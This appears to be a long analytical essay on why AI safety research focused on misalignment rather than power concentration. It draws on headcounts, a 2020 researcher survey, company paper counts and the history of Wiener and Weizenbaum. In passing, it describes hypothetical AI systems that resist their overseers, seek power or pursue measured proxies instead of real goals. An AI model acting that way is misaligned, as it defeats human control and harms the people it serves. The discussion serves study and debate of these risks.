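# Did AI Safety Put Misalignment Before Power Concentration Because of Who Founded It?

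## The question and the competing explanations

AI safety is research that tries to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI), in practice mostly catastrophic harm from future systems. It grew out of writing from around 2000 about machines that might one day far surpass human intelligence. For most of the time since, its researchers have worked mainly on misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. They have worked much less on the danger that AI lets a few people dominate everyone else, or slowly strips most people of influence without anyone seizing power.

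People disagree about why AI safety put misalignment before power concentration. Some critics attribute this to the founders, a small group with a shared outlook on technology and often on politics. Others think that anyone who took superhuman machines seriously would have started with misalignment, or they point to the theories the field inherited, or to the many people who already worried about concentrated power. The answer matters in practice because the field's priorities have spread. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) recounts that in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction from AI issued by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco organisation. It also reviews 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) and finds that few considered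 politics or the power of large technology companies. The sample leaves out the blogs and books in which much of the debate took place.

### Four dangers

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, defines an AI system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. The best-known picture of misalignment is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which someone gives a superintelligent system the task of making as many paperclips as possible. The system works out that it could make more by turning the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory, and that its overseers would stop it, so it prevents them from interfering. Asking for exactly one million paperclips and then a safe shutdown does not obviously help. The system can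 never be certain of its count, and more counting machinery always makes it slightly more certain, so it has a reason to convert the planet into a device for counting paperclips, even though nobody, including its owner, wants that.

The definition of alignment leaves something open, though. A system that faithfully serves a dictator is aligned with the dictator.

Power concentration is the danger that a small group of people uses AI to gain unchecked power over everyone else. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by Rose Hadshar, gives an invented example in which the AI systems do what the people behind them want. It was first published in April 2025 by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with large social benefits. In the example, an American company called Apex AI builds a system in 2029 that does AI research as well as human scientists, and its capabilities grow quickly.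 The US government fears China, so it puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex takes three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes to block a merger between Apex and its rival Paradox, the council's economic models forecast collapse, and the proposal fails. The models run on Apex's architecture and are subtly biased towards Apex. By 2035 the executives could seize control openly, but they don't need to.

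Gradual disempowerment can happen without any group planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the ways people now influence economies, cultures and states. People vote and choose what to buy. Institutions also depend on human work and thought, which gives them a reason to look after human interests. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. For example, a government funded by taxes on wages has a financial reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. If most of its revenue comes instead from the profits of AI companies, that reason disappears, even if elections continue. Each step can look sensible to the ministry or company that takes it.

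Structural risk is danger that arises from competition, incentives and institutions rather than from a single faulty system or malicious user. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, proposed the category because analysts sorted AI risks into accidents and misuse, and some dangers fitted neither. Their main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state's ability to strike back after an attack. Better data analysis might let one state track another's missiles and submarines. The second state, fearing it could lose its weapons, would then feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. A war that began this way might involve no AI on the battlefield.

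Zwetsloot and Dafoe also offer a structural explanation for an apparent accident. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the braking off. They feared an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest imagining one person behaving differently. If the level of risk would barely change, the cause is structural.

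These categories overlap. Burden and colleagues describe a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which companies and governments deploy many AI systems with goals such as reducing reported crime. The systems pursue the reported figure instead of what it was meant to measure, and people lose most of their control over a period of years, not at any single moment. This scenario involves both misalignment and gradual disempowerment. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list monopolistic markets, which are close to power concentration, among the possible structural effects of AI. Anyone measuring how much attention each danger received has to decide how to classify such cases.

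The answer also depends on what counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, note that researchers often treat work on the private concentration of power as marginal to AI safety or outside it, although it concerns harm from AI. Much of that work belongs to AI ethics, a neighbouring field that studies fairness, accountability and the social effects of systems already in use. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, distinguish safety researchers, who tend to trace a failure to a badly specified objective, from ethics researchers, who tend to trace it to the social system that produced the technology. The two groups seldom write papers together. Some of what looks like neglect of power may therefore be a division of labour between the fields, though that division would also need explaining.

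### The founding circle

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. It first aimed to build a safe advanced AI itself, and later turned to the dangers of other people's systems. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005 to study threats to humanity's survival and other large questions about its future. Their first audience was mostly transhumanists, people who favour using technology to overcome human biological limits. They met on internet mailing lists and later on blogs, and many held libertarian views. Here, "founding circle" means the founders, their first funders and this community up to about 2014, when Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the ideas to a much wider public.

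### Four explanations

The claim that founders' politics shaped AI safety's priorities has stronger and weaker versions. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang offered a strong one in a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed, arguing that Silicon Valley's capitalists imagine a machine that will stop at nothing because that is how they behave themselves. Salon, in *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017), quoted his conclusion that they had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, objected that the idea began outside Silicon Valley, with Bostrom in Oxford and Yudkowsky, who Alexander thought was living in Chicago at the time, and that technology billionaires took it up later. This is a good reply to Chiang, but it does not address the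 claim that the politics of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's own circle made some dangers easier to see than others.

A more sociological version doesn't depend on guesses about anyone's unconscious. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in a special issue of the journal First Monday, Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one community with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. These groups include effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future. Web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions help sustain the community and spread its ideas. Another version focuses on money. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes a passage from the same special issue saying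 that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what computer scientists can publish. Both versions explain how a priority persists better than they explain where it came from. A community can spread a sound judgement through forums and career advice as easily as a biased one.

The severity explanation is that misalignment got the most attention because it is the worst danger. Burden and colleagues summarize the early argument in three steps. First, AI capabilities will jump suddenly, producing a goal-directed system able to dominate the world. Second, almost any goal it might have leads to catastrophe, because resources and freedom from interference help with nearly every goal. Third, building such a system therefore ends in disaster unless it is designed with great care. If this is right, it hardly matters who owns the system, since the owner loses control along with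 everyone else. 80,000 Hours still ranks a takeover by power-seeking AI as its top problem, but it also notes in its profile of the problem that some of the dynamics that could let a misaligned system seize power could let the people who control an obedient system do the same. To that extent, severity alone does not separate the two dangers, and the ranking depends on how likely each one is, or on how much worse a future under an indifferent machine would be than one under a human tyrant.

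Another explanation is that AI safety inherited its focus from early theory. Early writers modelled an advanced AI as a rational agent, an idealised decision-maker that chooses whichever action has the highest expected value by its own goals. Many of them also expected a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman within days or months. These two assumptions make a single machine and its goals the natural subject of study, and leave companies, governments and citizens little time to act. Eric Drexler, who instead models advanced AI as many limited services with no single general agent, has complained that AI safety adopted an "unconditional anthropomorphism that approaches dogma" and so framed its problems too narrowly.

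According to Burden and colleagues, after 2014 researchers began to question these assumptions and to discuss other sources of catastrophe, such as deliberate misuse and nuclear instability. That fits the inherited-theory explanation. But social scientists and political scientists entered the field at about the same time, which fits the founder-politics explanation too. We therefore can't tell from the timing alone whether new theories or new people caused the change.

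Neglectedness is a measure of how few people and how little money already go to a problem. Someone who wants to do the most good with one more researcher may rationally pass over a grave danger that thousands of people already work on. Lawyers, officials, political scientists and campaigners have resisted concentrated power for centuries, while in 2000 almost nobody studied misaligned superintelligence. The weakness of this argument is that it depends on which work is counted. According to 80,000 Hours, many people work on power concentration in general, but only a few dozen work on the kind that AI could drive. If only those few dozen are counted, neglectedness now favours more work on power. Its profile still advises most readers to bear the risk in mind but not to work on it directly yet, because clumsy efforts could backfire. Early writers may also have held back for this reason, which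 is separate from neglectedness.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Founder politics | Writers with other politics weigh the risks differently, and attention shifts when the people change | Writers with opposed politics rank the risks alike, or newcomers keep the old ranking |
| Severity | People of any politics who take superhuman AI seriously put misalignment first | People who expect superhuman AI put power concentration first |
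| Inherited theory | Attention follows assumptions about agents and takeoff, and shifts when researchers revise them | Researchers give up the assumptions and keep the ranking |
| Neglectedness | Writers acknowledge power concentration and set it aside for stated reasons | Writers never mention it, or supply the reasons only after critics ask |

The severity prediction needs careful testing. If people mostly come to take superhuman AI seriously by reading Bostrom or Yudkowsky, their agreement with the two writers about misalignment is weak evidence. The views of people who reached the subject another way are more useful.

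### Explaining a priority and justifying it

The reasons people paid attention to a risk do not settle whether they were right to. Alexander made this point against Chiang by comparing AI risk to climate change. Many Hollywood celebrities speak out about global warming, and Hollywood has turned out to harbour serious abuse, but no one should conclude that fear of carbon dioxide is really an expression of celebrities' guilt. The physics is right or wrong regardless of who repeats it. Some of Alexander's readers replied that Chiang was writing about the dangers of capitalism and used AI as a way to look at them. They may well be right about the essay, but Alexander's point still holds. It also applies to explanations that flatter the founders, who could still have been wrong even if they put misalignment first because they judged it the gravest danger.

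How a consensus formed affects how much to trust it. A hundred researchers who read the same book as students and took advice from the same career service give less independent support to a claim than a hundred who reached it separately. Ahmed and her co-authors say that understanding the community's culture is crucial to evaluating its claims. They have a point in this limited sense, but understanding the culture is no substitute for examining the arguments.

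The other difficulty is that one explanation can be part of another. The founders may have picked theories that suited their politics, in which case politics would have acted through inherited theory. Severity can also depend on theory, since the three-step argument above is much stronger if progress comes in a sudden jump. Even how neglected a problem seems depends on which people working on it the observer knows about. But Burden and colleagues note that the rational-agent model mirrored a trend across AI research, which is evidence against reducing every explanation to politics. The founders could have learned the model from textbooks whatever they thought about markets or the state.

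When two explanations are hard to separate, the most informative cases are people to whom only one of the suspected causes applies. Examples include a writer who shared the founders' politics but rejected the idea of a sudden takeoff, and one who accepted their theory of agents but disliked their politics.

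## How uneven the attention has been

Nobody has taken a proper census of AI safety, so the evidence is limited to a handful of rough headcounts, a survey of researchers' beliefs and some attempts to sort papers by topic, all from 2020 or later. It can show whether the field that grew out of the founding circle neglects power concentration, but to learn what the founders themselves thought about, we have to read what they wrote.

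### Headcounts

80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 people research alignment and control (safeguards that limit the damage if an AI system is misaligned). It estimates that the number working directly on AI-enabled concentration of power is in the tens, although it ranks the two dangers as nearly equal. The 80,000 Hours profile of power concentration mentions a few dozen people, only some of whom work on the problem full time.

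The figure of 1,000 for alignment and control is less precise than it looks. It comes from a 2025 count of staff at AI safety organisations, which found about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. The 500 include campaigners, forecasters, officials at the European AI Office, and staff at the AI Now Institute, a New York research group known for criticising concentrated power in the technology industry. Some of these people arguably should be counted under power concentration instead.

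The compiler found organisations by searching online and estimated the staff of each from its website. Readers soon reported that some estimates were too low and others too high. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley thought it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and added that many academics work on safety without using the label. The count listed 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a member of the centre guessed that only about a quarter of its work concerned the governance of the most advanced AI.

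The smaller number is harder to check. 80,000 Hours describes it as the people it is aware of, but doesn't name them. It is also a headcount that includes part-timers, while the larger number is in full-time equivalents. If "a few dozen" means 24 to 60, and the larger number is really between 600 and 1,000, the ratio is somewhere between 10 to one and 40 to one.

Other estimates cover only the larger number, the count of people working on misalignment. Arb Research, a consultancy that reviews technical AI safety every year, estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents work "in some sense" on what it calls iterative alignment, or adjusting a model's behaviour by further training on its outputs. Most large AI companies have teams that do this every day, partly because customers want a chatbot that follows instructions. The 2025 count, by contrast, lists only 40 technical safety staff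 at Anthropic and 15 at OpenAI. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated staffing at the companies and concluded that the people focused on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. The size of the misalignment side therefore depends heavily on how much routine product work is counted as safety.

Spending is skewed the same way as the headcounts. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of one public grant programme on AI-enabled power concentration, worth $4 million, though it said more money was available privately. It estimates that governments and grantmakers spend up to $1 billion a year on alignment and control, but says the true amount could be much lower. The gap is probably real, though comparing one programme with a year's total exaggerates it.

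The non-technical part of the field has also grown faster than the technical part. An earlier edition of the 2025 count gave 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff for 2022, so technical staff doubled in three years and non-technical staff grew fivefold. Much of the non-technical growth is in policy and advocacy about misaligned or dangerous systems, but nobody has broken it down by the danger it addresses.

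### What researchers believed

People can work on one danger and worry equally about another. In August 2020 the researchers behind *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* wrote to 135 people who worked on AI safety and governance, most of them at leading organisations. These included the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the later name of the Singularity Institute. Seventy-five replied. The questionnaire asked them to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and to say how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause:

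- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world. This is the scenario most readers remember from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.
- Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and once the systems are capable enough, people die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure in place of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence.
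- Humans fight a war that would not have led to catastrophe without developments in AI.
- One or more people or groups deliberately misuse AI.

The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other scenarios". The means were between 15% and 18% for each of the five, and 25% for "other scenarios". Respondents disagreed widely. Nearly nine in ten gave 10% or less to at least two of the scenarios, while every scenario received 70% or more from at least one person. Respondents also had little confidence in their estimates, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (complete uncertainty) to 6 (complete certainty).

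The first three scenarios involve misaligned systems, and the median respondent gave them 50% in total. But the third, the Christiano scenario about reported crime, is also a case of gradual disempowerment. The mean probabilities for the other two add up to only about one third.

The survey is less helpful on power concentration, because it did not offer that as an option. Someone who feared that a government would use obedient AI to rule forever might have put this under misuse or under "other", and the published results do not separate these answers out. The results do show that, in 2020, many people in the field thought a catastrophe could easily come from something other than a misaligned machine. However, the researchers who ran the survey remarked that the single-system scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, although respondents thought it no more likely. They added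 that almost all the others had become prominent only in the previous four years or so.

The survey results count against a simple version of the severity explanation. Every scenario in the survey was a catastrophe on the largest scale, so differences in severity should have mattered less than usual. Researchers who worked on misalignment because it was by far the most likely route to disaster should have given it most of the probability, and many respondents did not.

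There are more charitable readings. Misalignment may have looked like by far the most likely danger when respondents chose their careers, and 69% said they had lowered their estimate for the single-system scenario since then. Moving from machine learning to political science takes much longer than changing an opinion, and employers and funders have their own plans. Or respondents may have thought war just as likely as misalignment but left it to the many people who already study it, as the neglectedness explanation would suggest.

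There might also be no gap between what researchers believed and what they worked on. The published summary does not separate technical researchers from governance researchers. If the technical researchers assigned most of their probability to misalignment and the governance researchers assigned most of theirs to war and misuse, each group was working on what it feared, and the average is even only because it combines the two groups.

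The survey has other weaknesses, which the researchers acknowledged. Only 56% of those invited replied, and the scenarios may have overlapped. The definition of catastrophe included disasters caused by humanity using too little AI, which some respondents may not have realised. The results are also six years old and come from people who had already decided that AI risk was worth a career. The survey is still better evidence about beliefs than a headcount, since a person's job also depends on who is hiring.

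### Papers and research agendas

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers by topic in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published the papers between January 2022 and July 2024.

| Topic | Aim | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train systems on people's preferences, including where people struggle to judge the output | 31 |
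| Mechanistic interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep systems reliable on unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Detect and inhibit power-seeking by AI systems | 3 |
| Honest AI | Get systems to report their beliefs accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are intrinsically safe, for instance with formal proofs | 2 |
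| Unlearning | Remove dangerous abilities | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Create small examples of misbehaviour to study | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the harm a misaligned system can do | 0 |

"Power-seeking" here means power-seeking by machines. No topic covers people who use AI to gain power, mostly because of the study's scope. Delaney and colleagues looked for technical research on building systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They excluded technical work that supports governance and work on the setting in which systems operate, so they would probably have excluded a paper on how to stop an executive from taking control of a company's AI workforce. The zero for multi-agent safety is more significant, because that topic was in scope and comes closest to structural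 risk. DeepMind had published papers about how AI systems interact in general, but none specifically about making those interactions safe.

Commercial incentives explain some of the pattern. Delaney and colleagues considered how each topic affects a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique but also made chatbots more helpful, so a company would want it regardless of what Bostrom or Yudkowsky had written. Demonstrations of AI deception offer fewer benefits, and the companies published one paper on them. The 80 papers are therefore better evidence of what is useful to AI companies than of the founding circle's influence. Companies also have little obvious reason to publish studies of how an AI company might seize power.

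The totals are noisy. Delaney and colleagues initially left out relevant papers because of a bug in the code, and later issued a correction. When Stein-Perlman (2024), in *IAPS*, shared the study on the online forum LessWrong, a reader, Arthur Conmy, found that the data missed about half of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability papers from the period. Adding them would raise the count for a topic that was already large.

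A successor study, *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025), draws on a much bigger collection of 9,439 generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities. In it, "governance research" means technical and applied work on safety and reliability, so the title could easily mislead someone looking for research on who should control AI.

Arb Research's third yearly review of technical safety, covering 2025, describes about 70 research agendas. It defines AI safety as technical work to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects on the world. The word "unintended" excludes research on how to stop a general from taking over a country with an obedient AI army, because the general intends the result. The review also explicitly leaves out misuse, policy, strategy and indirect risks.

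Even within these limits, about half a dozen of the agendas go beyond a single machine and its goals. Some researchers use game theory to predict how groups of AI systems will behave. Others want to base an AI system's values on something like a social contract, or to treat markets and institutions that rely on AI as aligned or misaligned themselves. The review also tags many agendas with the standard problems they address. Most of these problems concern machines, such as a superintelligence fooling its supervisors, but one is whether the decisive steps towards advanced AI happen through fair and sane processes. So technical researchers do study some structural dangers. Arb Research describes its coverage as shallow, with about two hours spent on each entry, and the review probably misses early work of this kind more often than established work.

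### Where the boundary runs

All these counts start with a definition of AI safety and then measure how much of the work within it concerns power. The picture changes if AI ethics is included. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and sorted them by keywords. They classed 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed. By this measure ethics, where researchers routinely ask whose interests a system serves, is about as large as safety. The sample leaves out preprints and blog posts, where a lot of safety research appears, so it may understate the amount of safety work.

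Roytburg and Miller also measured how often safety researchers work with people who study power. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. About 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the two fields.

Still, the 2,959 ethics papers can't all be counted as work on power concentration. Many concern biased data or opaque decisions, and a paper on a hiring tool that rejects qualified women has little bearing on whether a group could gain unchecked control of a country. Competition lawyers who study the ownership of chips and data centres come closer, as do scholars of state surveillance, but most of them study power that companies and governments already hold or could soon acquire. Few ask whether a small group with an AI workforce could rule permanently, which is the danger 80,000 Hours means when it counts a few dozen people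 working on it.

That strictness is reasonable, but 80,000 Hours applies it only to work on takeover by people. The 1,000 include anyone at a safety organisation who studies how to resist malicious prompts or how models store facts, and much of that research would be worth doing even if no machine ever tried to take over. Under a similarly strict test for misalignment, only seven of the 80 company papers would count. These cover power-seeking, honesty, model organisms or control, the topics most directly concerned with a system that works against its makers. If the same share held among the 600 technical researchers, about 50 people would be working on takeover by machines as directly as the few dozen work on takeover by people.

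That figure is surely too low. Much research on human feedback exists because people will struggle to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and many interpretability researchers hope to catch a deceptive model by looking inside it. Independent groups such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research also specialise in topics on which the companies published little. But the calculation shows how much of the 40 to one ratio could come from counting one side generously and the other strictly. A ratio nearer 10 to one seems easier to defend, and it applies only to people who already expect AI to become powerful enough to take over the world or to let someone else do so.

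## Wiener, Weizenbaum and the older view of computers as a source of power

Before the term "artificial intelligence" existed, people already worried that computers would concentrate power. They worried almost as early that a machine might carry out the wrong goal too well. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), discussed both worries in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), a popular book. He returned to the danger of wrong goals in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), an article in *Science*. AI safety later took up the worry about wrong goals far more than the worry about power.

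Wiener had a personal reason to think about power. During the Second World War he worked on predicting an aircraft's path so that a gun could hit it, and afterwards founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In January 1947 the Atlantic Monthly printed his letter to a researcher at an aircraft company, who had asked for a wartime paper to use in work on guided missiles. Wiener refused. He wrote that the atomic bomb had shown that scientists end up giving unlimited power to the people they least trust with it.

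He wrote *Cybernetics* the same year. Some colleagues hoped that a better understanding of people and society would outweigh what the new science was adding to "the concentration of power", which Wiener called "a very slight hope". Trade unions might have been a counterweight, but in a passage reproduced in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, Wiener complained that union officials knew about wages and working conditions and were unprepared for larger questions about whether labour would survive at all.

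### The governing machine

*Cybernetics* came out in October 1948. On 28 December, Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar with a strong interest in logic, reviewed it in Le Monde under a headline about a "machine à gouverner", a governing machine. According to Triclot's *La machine à gouverner* (2010), the review was one of the first articles about the new computers in the general press, at a time when France had no computers and the rest of the world had almost none. *Règne machinal* (2021), a pamphlet by the French activist group Pièces et main d'œuvre, reprints most of the review.

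Dubarle started from the fact that the new machines all gathered information and worked out a decision from it, whether they were aiming an anti-aircraft gun or playing chess. A bigger machine might collect figures on production and markets, allow for the average psychology of the population, and calculate what people would probably do next. Its predictions couldn't be certain, but the gun-aiming machines worked even though nobody could be certain where a pilot under fire would turn.

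He then turned to game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. If politics is a game with many players, a state with a governing machine becomes the best-informed player in every part of the game and the only one that coordinates all the others. Because it plays better than anyone else, it can make the other players choose between ruin and cooperation with its plan without using violence.

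Dubarle thought such a machine was still some way off because people react to each turn of the game and change its rules as they go. Gallup's pollsters, for example, had just failed to predict Harry Truman's election as president. Dubarle could see only two ways society might become predictable enough. Most people could remain ignorant while skilled players exploited them, perhaps using an organised method to dull their awareness, or people could willingly leave decisions to a few privileged players. He thought either would produce a state that made Hobbes's Leviathan, an all-powerful sovereign, seem "a pleasant joke".

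80,000 Hours described much the same danger in 2025 with its invented company Apex, which defeats a president by supplying the government's economic forecasts. Dubarle's ruler is a state rather than a company, but both gain control by knowing more than everyone else.

Wiener quoted the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* and answered it (the wording here comes from his 1954 revision). He thought the real danger was that one person, or "a block of human beings", might use such machines to increase their control over everyone else, even though the machines could do nothing on their own. He did not fear that the governing machine would take control by itself, because it was far too crude, with less than a thousandth of a person's capacity for independent, purposeful behaviour.

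Political leaders might also govern without the machine, through techniques that treated people mechanically, and Wiener thought this had already begun. Government agencies in Washington were applying game theory to military problems, and he saw signs that the Soviet Union was doing the same. He described the result as a sort of governing machine made of officials. He took some comfort in the fact that a machine could not yet allow for how much people differ, so it could dominate only a society whose members had become almost identical.

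The first edition, from 1950, made Wiener's argument about power more bluntly than the 1954 revision. Steve Heims, a historian of science who introduced the 1989 reprint, points out that Wiener first called the book a protest against the inhuman use of human beings, by which he meant organisations in which all orders come from above and none return. Wiener said this was the ideal of fascists and of strong men in business and government. The 1954 edition gave more space to the philosophy of probability and dropped most of the closing attack on American politics. Heims connects these changes to the anti-communist atmosphere and to what a publisher would have preferred at the time.

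### The purpose put into the machine

A few pages after his answer to Dubarle, Wiener discussed W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. He thought a decision-making machine that could not learn would be literal-minded in the same way. He thought one that could learn would be no safer, because nothing would oblige it to make the decisions people would have made or would accept.

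Wiener wrote that armies, corporations and government bureaus were machines of flesh and blood, and that they could answer the wrong question as disastrously as computers could. Researchers who now ask whether markets and institutions are aligned are returning to an old idea.

Wiener gave the full argument in his 1960 article. He began by rejecting the common belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. His evidence was an IBM program that played checkers. From time to time it reviewed earlier games and adjusted how much weight it gave to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat its programmer, who no longer knew what it would do or why.

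People may be able to understand any machine eventually, but if it works much faster than they do, they may understand it only after it has finished. Being able to switch it off does not solve the problem, because the operator may not know when to do so. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are healthy but who falls over because he cannot sense the position of his own body.

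In one of Wiener's examples, the owner of a bottle factory sets it to produce as much as possible, and goes bankrupt with a warehouse full of bottles before he learns he should have stopped six months earlier. In another, a machine decides when to launch nuclear weapons. It cannot learn from real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may choose a strategy that wins under those rules but destroys the country.

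Wiener concludes that anyone who starts a fast machine they cannot easily interrupt needs to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Nearly all of AI safety's early account of misalignment is already here, except that Wiener does not argue that a machine would try to acquire resources or resist its operators whatever its goal, and does not expect it to improve itself suddenly. He does say that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, and that the two don't go together. He suggests that a clever Greek slave in Rome must often have dominated his master.

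Wiener's view of machines had changed. The Victorian novelist Samuel Butler had imagined machines conquering humanity, and in the book Wiener advised readers not to take him too seriously. In the article he complained that people dismissed Butler too easily, and said the catastrophe was coming "nearer and nearer" as machines improved.

Wiener also writes far less about power in the article. He writes throughout about what "we" want, or what the country wants, and doesn't ask who gets to decide. The factory in his example has an owner, but the only harm he considers there is the owner's bankruptcy.

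### Who stood to gain

Other writers developed the warning about power, and they disagreed about who would benefit. Lewis Mumford, an American historian and critic of technology, gave the broadest account in his 1964 essay "Authoritarian and Democratic Technics". He used "democratic" for tools and methods that craftsmen, farmers and small communities control themselves. Authoritarian technology began with ancient kings, who organised thousands of labourers into a single human machine to build pyramids and canals. In its modern form, Mumford argued, authority lies in the system itself rather than in a king, and even the scientists and managers who run the system have to serve it. He thought people accept this in return for abundance. Mumford's ancient kings are a case of concentrated power, but his modern system is closer to gradual disempowerment.

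In the mid-1960s, advisers to the US government proposed a national data centre that would improve statistics by bringing together records held by separate agencies. Critics at congressional hearings in 1966 saw that officials could also link the records to assemble a file on any citizen, and the centre was never built. It would have given federal officials more power without any new legal authority, because looking someone up would have become much easier.

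Lucien Kalfon, who had trained at the national school for senior civil servants, made a French version of the argument in Le Monde in 1980, again under a headline about governing machines. In the text reprinted by Pièces et main d'œuvre, he reports that France had 120,000 automated files and that the average person appeared in 200 of them. Each office held only part of a person's information, but linking the files would give a full picture, and computers could deduce facts the person had never supplied. Slow paperwork had let people escape notice. Kalfon thought governing machines made their owners more effective but not wiser.

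Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made the case from inside AI research. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions, and he was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that computers had arrived just in time to save American institutions from having to change. Large organisations faced more complexity than their old methods could handle, and without computers they might have had to reform or decentralise. On this account, computers mostly benefited people who already had power. Weizenbaum also asked why the Defense Department was paying for research on speech recognition, and suspected that governments would use the technology to monitor telephone calls in bulk.

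Weizenbaum also argued that officials relied on the results of programs that no single person understood. Many programmers had built and altered the largest ones over several years. He quoted the warning in Wiener's 1960 article that understanding might come too late, and said that this had already happened. People worried about superintelligence also draw on the article, but Weizenbaum read it as an explanation of how officials could exercise power without answering for it.

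Heims names Weizenbaum as one of the writers who continued Wiener's work. Another was the historian David Noble, whose *Forces of Production* (1984) described how automated machine tools took skill away from machinists, and the political process that brought this about. In Noble's history, the managers gained because they no longer depended so much on what the machinists knew.

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility grew out of discussions among researchers in Palo Alto in 1981 and became a formal organisation in 1983. Its first concern was nuclear war. Members opposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a missile shield, partly because nobody could test its software under realistic conditions. The system would also have to respond within minutes, which would leave elected leaders little time to decide, so authority would pass in practice to military planners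 and the software they had commissioned. The group later worked on privacy and computers in the workplace. It named an annual award after Wiener and gave it to Weizenbaum in 1988.

### Which Wiener AI safety inherited

AI safety writers usually know Wiener from the 1960 article. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, includes a short history of the subject and cites the article there on the difficulty of giving a machine the right purpose. Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook and is one of the best-known academics working on misalignment. The history in *TASRA* starts with Butler, continues with Alan Turing, Wiener and I. J. Good, who in the 1960s described machines that design better machines, and then moves to Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others. It does not mention Dubarle, Mumford or Weizenbaum.

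The history by Burden and colleagues also leaves out Wiener, at least from its section on early ideas, which moves from Turing and Good to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. On LessWrong, the post *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* sets passages from the 1960 article beside Yudkowsky's writing on wishes and on friendly AI. Its author was "struck by the strong overlap", which sounds like a rediscovery and suggests that Wiener was not standard reading on the forum. The resemblance may exist more because Wiener and Yudkowsky both thought about literal-minded genies than because Wiener directly influenced Yudkowsky.

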